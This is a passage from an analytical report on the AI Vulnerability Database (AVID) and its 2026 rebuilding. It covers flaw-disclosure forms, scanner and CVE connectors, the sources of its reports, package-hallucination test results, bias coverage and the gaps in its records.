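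ARVA's members later worked with other researchers on this problem. Blili-Hamelin and Butters contributed to a 2025 paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. Butters was also an author of the 2026 follow-up, which introduced FLARE-AI, an open-source form that lets someone write one report and send it to several recipients. Its developers consulted 49 experts, three of them from ARVA and AVID, and compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four of the 12 appear here:

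| | AVID | AI Incident Database | MITRE ATLAS | CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 6 | 7 | 15 | 13 |
| Total fields | 13–19 | 19 | 53 | 23–29 |
| Allows anonymous reports | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has a process for sharing reports with others affected | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has a route to public disclosure | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The comparison used the AVID form as it stood in July 2025. Only two of the 12 systems had a lower minimum of required fields, so by then the form's length was probably not the main reason for the shortage of reports. A bigger weakness was that AVID, like three of the other systems, had no process for passing reports to affected companies or governments. Sasikanth had promised disclosure to "interested parties" in an early post, and ARVA had told NTIA that the company should usually be told first. Anyone who used AVID's form apparently had to contact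 the company separately.

Like most of the others, AVID's form lacked guidance on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Only the AI Incident Database offered any. Such guidance matters because possessing or sending such an image, even as evidence, can be a crime.

FLARE-AI fills both gaps. It directs people with evidence of child abuse to the proper authorities and can send other reports to developers, databases and security agencies. One recipient is CERT, whose staff can decide whether a report merits action, issue a CVE number and coordinate disclosure among the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT comes close to being the adjudicating body that ARVA wanted, at least for security flaws.

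Longpre, Zhu and colleagues designed their reports to fit AVID's Security, Ethics and Performance categories. They list the AI Incident Database, MITRE and CERT among the main organizations they developed the system with, but not AVID. The compatible format would make it easy for AVID to take in reports, but it does not show that AVID has received any.

### Working partnerships and mere listings

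AVID and ARVA appear on many lists, which can make their network look larger than it is. For example, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes AVID, but being listed does not involve working with the OECD.

ARVA's membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium is a little more significant. The government set up the consortium to support its new AI Safety Institute, and NIST listed ARVA among the first members in February 2024. The membership was very broad, including OpenAI and Anthropic but also BP, Bank of America and John Deere. Membership alone is little evidence of what ARVA contributed. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

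Giskard, a company that makes software for finding faults in AI models, uses AVID's taxonomy to label the problems its scanner finds, according to its documentation page *AVID*. In a tutorial, Giskard scans a question-answering program built on GPT-3.5 for made-up answers, then converts the results into AVID's format. Users can submit these reports to AVID or keep them. The connection worked technically, but there is no sign that it brought in many reports. None of AVID's eight early reports came from Giskard, and AVID does not name the company among the main sources of its 2026 records.

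AVID also hosted tools that let people test AI and report the results to AVID. Its partners at Stanford, led by Michelle Lam, developed IndieLabel for people without programming skills. It lets them check how Perspective API, a widely used detector of toxic comments, treats topics they care about. Earlier research had found that Perspective sometimes flags harmless comments, especially in discussions by or about marginalized groups. AVID's *Tools for vulnerability discovery* describes AVID's version of IndieLabel as the only one open to the public.

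AVID's volunteers built a second tool, BiasAware, themselves. A user uploads a dataset, and the app checks it for gender bias in three ways.

In May 2026, only one of the four apps on AVID's Hugging Face page, *AI vulnerability Database (AVID)*, was still running. It turns a link to a research paper into an AVID report. The page listed IndieLabel and BiasAware as "sleeping", which usually means that nobody has used an app recently and that it will restart when someone opens it. Majumdar's bias-testing app, which prepares reports like AVID's first ones, had stopped with an error.

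## The 2026 rebuilding around general-purpose AI

At the first release, Majumdar wrote that AVID would "expand quickly", but for three years it barely grew. In early 2026 he and his colleagues rebuilt it, and within weeks it had hundreds of new reports. AVID's list of March 23, 2026 groups them by the year in their identifiers:

| Year | Reports |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 |
| 2023 | 3 |
| 2024 | 0 |
| 2025 | 25 |
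| 2026 | 707 |

### The gap in the records

The figure of 25 reports for 2025 probably overstates how many AVID published that year. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a March 2026 survey by four researchers at the telecom company Orange, found only two AVID reports from 2025. Two of the 25 are dated January 17, 2025, and the survey reproduces one of them. The other 23 are all test results dated May 26, 2025. AVID's dates are not always publication dates, so volunteers may have run these tests in May and published the results only during the rebuilding.

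AVID's reports have a gap of almost 22 months, between March 26, 2023 and January 17, 2025. The only exceptions are a few reports that it added in 2026 about flaws from 2024 and early January 2025. Orange's researchers fairly described its activity as "present but not continuous".

Majumdar gave no reason for the gap when he announced the rebuilding. A lack of software does not explain it, because by May 2024 AVID's Python SDK, a toolkit for programmers, could already import CVE entries and case studies from MITRE ATLAS. AVID also updated two of its testing apps, in July 2024 and April 2025. The volunteers could add records in bulk, but apparently nobody was doing so regularly. ARVA's policy work and public events may have taken up much of their time.

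### A narrower scope and a larger aim

Majumdar announced the new version in an undated post for AVID, probably in early March 2026. It narrowed AVID's scope from all of machine learning to general-purpose AI (GPAI), which includes generative models that anyone can download, closed systems such as ChatGPT, the tools and libraries that developers build with, and finished applications and agents. AVID kept its older records as "legacy entries".

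He argued that many serious failures now occur in the system around a model. One of his examples was a flaw that lets an attacker delete files through DB-GPT, an open-source framework for building AI applications that work with databases. Another was a faulty permission check in Lunary, a tool for developers.

The release added 277 reports. The records numbered up to R0253 and those labeled 2025 total 276, so they probably made up most or all of it. AVID added about 450 more reports by March 23. Majumdar had promised a new release every one or two weeks, and the dates of the later batches, from March 10 to 17, fit that schedule, but two weeks is too short to show that AVID can keep it up. By comparison, the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents over a longer period, from May through July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

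Majumdar wanted AVID to become "public-interest infrastructure" for AI safety. It would automatically collect results from open-source scanners and auditing tools and pass them on to the teams building AI. Developers would record failures as part of their normal work. Automation would also address AVID's old difficulty in getting people to submit reports, since a scanner can produce dozens without anyone filling in a form.

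### How the connectors work

AVID relies on connectors, small programs that translate data from other sources into AVID's format. One takes a CVE number, fetches the entry from the National Vulnerability Database and copies it into the fields of an AVID report. Others convert results from garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, and from Inspect, an evaluation framework developed by the UK's AI Safety Institute.

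AVID built an AI agent that drafts reports of failures described on web pages. A user gives it one address, and it collects the information and writes a report ready to submit. AVID had tried a simpler version in 2023, an app that worked from links to research papers. The agent saves people from filling out a long form, but someone still has to check that the draft is right.

The 2026 reports come from five kinds of source, judging by their titles and the sources Majumdar named:

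| Source | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| garak scans of six models | 511 | 72.3% |
| CVE entries | 93 | 13.2% |
| Jailbreaks from 0DIN | 66 | 9.3% |
| Other disclosures | 30 | 4.2% |
| Inspect evaluations | 7 | 1.0% |
| Total | 707 | 100% |

Jailbreaks are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions. 0DIN is Mozilla's bug-bounty program for generative AI. The other disclosures include failures found by the security companies Wiz and Mindgard, many of them in AI coding assistants.

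Most of the growth therefore came from running one scanner on six models. The database does not yet update automatically, because someone has to start each scan and publish the results. The scan records discussed below list no contributors, so it is unclear whether outside developers contributed any of them.

### What AVID adds to a CVE entry

The DB-GPT flaw is an example of how AVID handles CVE entries. Version 0.6.0 of DB-GPT did not check the file name passed to its function for deleting uploaded files, so an attacker could delete any file on the server by supplying its location. The flaw became CVE-2024-10830. AVID (2026) copied the entry as an advisory, AVID-2026-R0010, with a severity score of 8.2 out of 10 and the standard code for this type of programming mistake.

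AVID then added two tags from its own taxonomy, "software vulnerability" and "deployment". It also named the project's developer, eosphoros-ai, as the deployer, although anyone who installs DB-GPT can deploy it.

A second DB-GPT flaw, CVE-2024-10833, lets an attacker write files to the server. AVID (2026) gave it the same two tags. AVID's entry adds very little for someone who already has the CVE number. Its severity score of 9.1 and the formula behind the score match those for the same flaw in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities (*PYSEC-2026-324*, 2026).

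AVID's founders wanted to record failures that CVE handled badly, not ordinary programming mistakes. But the DB-GPT and Lunary flaws that Majumdar used to explain the rebuilding are ordinary programming mistakes, and both already had CVE numbers.

Copying them could still help an engineer choosing an AI tool, who might like to see its software flaws next to results on how models behave, without searching hundreds of thousands of CVE entries. But that depends on good coverage. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, while AVID's list has 58 CVE-based reports dated that year, less than 3% of that number. Trend Micro may have used a broader definition of AI, but the gap is so large that an engineer could not take a tool's absence from AVID as a sign that it was safe.

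The selection also depends heavily on which lists AVID imported. Of the 93 CVE-based reports, 58 came from a series of AI security digests by Mileva, and none of those is dated later than April 9, 2025. Another 34 concern OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can control through chat apps. Some imports seem to fall outside the new scope, including a flaw in Microsoft accounts and one in a face-recognition service. Four have titles containing only the word "vulnerability" and a CVE number. Someone reading through the list would probably have noticed these problems, so AVID seems to have published the imports with little editing.

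### Does AVID neglect deployment?

Orange's researchers also wrote that AVID focuses on the development phase and "does not currently cover deployment or operational aspects." This misdescribes the taxonomy. Deployment is the last of the six lifecycle stages on AVID's taxonomy page, and the survey lists it too. The survey also reproduces an AVID report with the deployment tag, about a model that rates the same neutral sentence differently depending on the country it mentions. Both DB-GPT reports have the tag as well.

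The survey is inconsistent about AVID in another way. It groups AVID with frameworks that offer guidance on good practice, but later recommends it as a more direct source of vulnerability data than those frameworks.

The criticism is stronger if "operational" means information about attacks in progress. The survey was for analysts who track attackers, who would want to know whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what traces an attack leaves. The DB-GPT report covers neither. AVID's scan reports come from tests of a model on its own, which reveal little about how it would behave inside a company's product.

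### One test, one report

To scan a model, garak runs a series of tests called probes. Each probe sends the model a set of prompts, and a detector checks the answers for a particular failure. garak saves everything in a log. Another command converts the log into AVID's format, according to the *report (AVID)* page of garak's documentation. When AVID announced its connection with garak, it argued that weaknesses found automatically should be shared so that others could learn from them.

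AVID-2026-R0192 is a typical result. The probe tested whether Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, would recommend Python packages that do not exist. A package is a bundle of ready-made code, and if a model invents one, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. AVID (2026) recorded that the model passed 236 times out of 240, a score of 98.3. The report is classified as a measurement at the evaluation stage of the lifecycle, but its domain and subcategory fields are blank.

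AVID published a separate report for every probe. Five of the six models have 88 reports each, and the sixth, from Mistral, has 71, for a total of 511. If AVID had published one report per model, there would be six reports instead of 511, and the 2026 total would be 202.

A report is supposed to document "one concrete occurrence" of a failure, but some of these reports describe no failure. When garak tested whether OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would invent packages in Raku, a less common programming language, the model passed all 240 attempts, but AVID (2026) still gave the result its own report number. AVID (2026) did the same for a perfect score on Rust packages.

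Such results are still worth keeping because they allow comparison. On the Raku test, AVID (2026) recorded three failures in 240 for a model from Liquid AI and 43 for Google's gemma-3n-E4B-it. An engineer who needs Raku code would want to know that the Google model failed 18% of the time, but without the other results it would be hard to tell whether that was normal.

The smaller difference is much weaker evidence, because chance could easily account for three failures against none. If the 240 attempts were independent, a model with a true failure rate of 1.2% would still pass them all about one time in 20, so even a perfect score leaves some doubt.

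These comparisons would be easier to use in one table per test, or one report per model, than across hundreds of pages. AVID also does little to help readers judge a score. It gives the Google model's 82.1 the same green marker as the Liquid AI model's 98.8. None of its 2026 reports is classed as a detection, the class for measurements that count as critical, whereas all five reports in the first release were.

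### Less room for ethics

The first five reports were all about demographic bias. In 2026, seven of the 707 reports, or 1%, come from tests designed to measure bias, though the number of such reports has not fallen. Roughly a tenth of the 88 garak probes, including tests for slurs and bullying, bear on ethics. The 23 Inspect results from 2025 are about other risks, such as a model having knowledge useful for making weapons or helping with harmful tasks.

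AVID has made some effort to correct the imbalance. Majumdar and Raj reported in *AVID Announces the Inspect AI connector, contributes Bias Benchmarks* that AVID had added two bias tests to Inspect's public collection. One, BBQ, tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the information needed to answer it. AVID had used the other, BOLD, for one of its first reports. AVID's connector reads the results file and extracts the model's details, the scores and the source of the test data.

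AVID ran BBQ on six models but BOLD on only one, Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct. AVID (2026) recorded the BOLD results as AVID-2026-R0709. One measure, "regard", estimates how favorably a text portrays a group. It averaged 0.540 for prompts about gender, 0.221 for religion and -0.076 for political ideology.

These figures reveal little about bias because the report gives only one average for each category, so readers can't compare groups within a category, such as women and men. AVID's 2022 report on BOLD was more informative because it compared one religion with others. The program that calculates regard was trained on examples about gender and race, so it may be less reliable for religion and politics. The report has no Ethics tag, so someone filtering the database for ethics would miss it.

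The narrower scope also affects which ethical failures AVID covers. Its legacy entries include predictive policing, software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and an algorithm for rating teachers. None of these is general-purpose AI, so similar failures would no longer qualify. People can still report such harms to the AI Incident Database, but AVID had set out to provide reproducible evidence that the older database lacked. In April 2026, the mission statement on AVID's home page still covered AI "models, datasets, and systems" in general and gave ethics equal standing with security and performance.

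Performance is somewhat better covered. Seven of garak's 88 probes test whether models invent software packages, which is both an accuracy failure and a security risk. But a search by domain would miss the reports described above, because AVID left their domain field empty.

### The Taxonomy Library

AVID originally sorted every record with its own taxonomy of Security, Ethics and Performance. In the rebuilt version, that taxonomy is one of several schemes in a Taxonomy Library. Users can also sort records by attack techniques from MITRE ATLAS, by CVSS (the standard formula for scoring the severity of software flaws), or by their own scheme in the MISP format.

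Majumdar argued that no single taxonomy could cover everything that might go wrong with AI, especially while the field was so new. Different professions also need different categories. Security teams want severity scores, policy teams want categories that match regulations, and engineers think in stages of development. The library lets all three work from the same evidence.

The DB-GPT report shows how this can work, since a security analyst can find it by severity score and a developer by lifecycle stage. But most of that information came with the CVE entry. A garak result has a pass rate but no severity score, and someone has to decide which categories apply. In the scan reports above, nobody has assigned even AVID's own domains. Adding more taxonomies will not help users find these reports until someone classifies them.

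### Waiting for a definition

AVID now publishes only reports. Its most recent vulnerability records are from the 2023 list. Majumdar explained that the field had not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, and that AVID wanted to work with practitioners and research organizations on a standard definition. Until then, AVID uses a working definition that it expects to change. He did not say who would decide on the standard definition or when.

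This position was more cautious than the group's in 2022, when it asked NIST to widen the definition to include unintentional flaws. One advantage is that evidence from a test remains valid whatever people decide to call the failure, and AVID can group the reports later.

In the meantime, AVID has given up the part of its design that connected related reports. Inventing packages is a failure common to several models, so it would make an obvious vulnerability record, with each scan attached as evidence. Readers now have to find the scans separately. AVID could have grouped the scans under its working definition and revised the records later, especially since CVE works without a strict definition.

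An earlier paper, *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024), proposed a new AI vulnerability database without waiting for agreement and listed 15 things that each record should contain. The database was meant to cover biased training data, but the four proposed classes of weakness were poor checks on malicious inputs, poor filtering of data, algorithms that are easy to mislead, and weak privacy protection. None of them clearly covers a model that learned a stereotype from ordinary text, which is the kind of failure AVID began with.

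Their list is a useful check on what AVID's reports leave out. Some of the elements appear here, with the DB-GPT file-deletion report and the Kimi report on Python packages:

| Element | DB-GPT report | Kimi report |
|---|---|---|
| Affected model or system | Yes | Yes |
| Type of weakness | Yes | Only in the description |
| Root cause | Yes, in the description | No |
| Severity score | 8.2 | No, only a pass rate |
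| How someone could exploit it | Yes | No |
| Who reported it | Blank | Blank |
| How to fix or reduce it | No | No |
| Whether it has been fixed | No | No |

Some of these gaps are not AVID's fault. Perhaps nobody knows why Kimi invents a package name. Fazelnia and colleagues said that a reliable severity score for AI needed more research. The standard severity formula was designed for software that stays the same until someone changes it, and it does not account for harms such as worse decisions.

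The missing fixes are harder to excuse, because AVID's mission statement lists mitigation techniques among the information AVID aims to store. The DB-GPT report identifies version 0.6.0 as unsafe but does not include which version to install instead.
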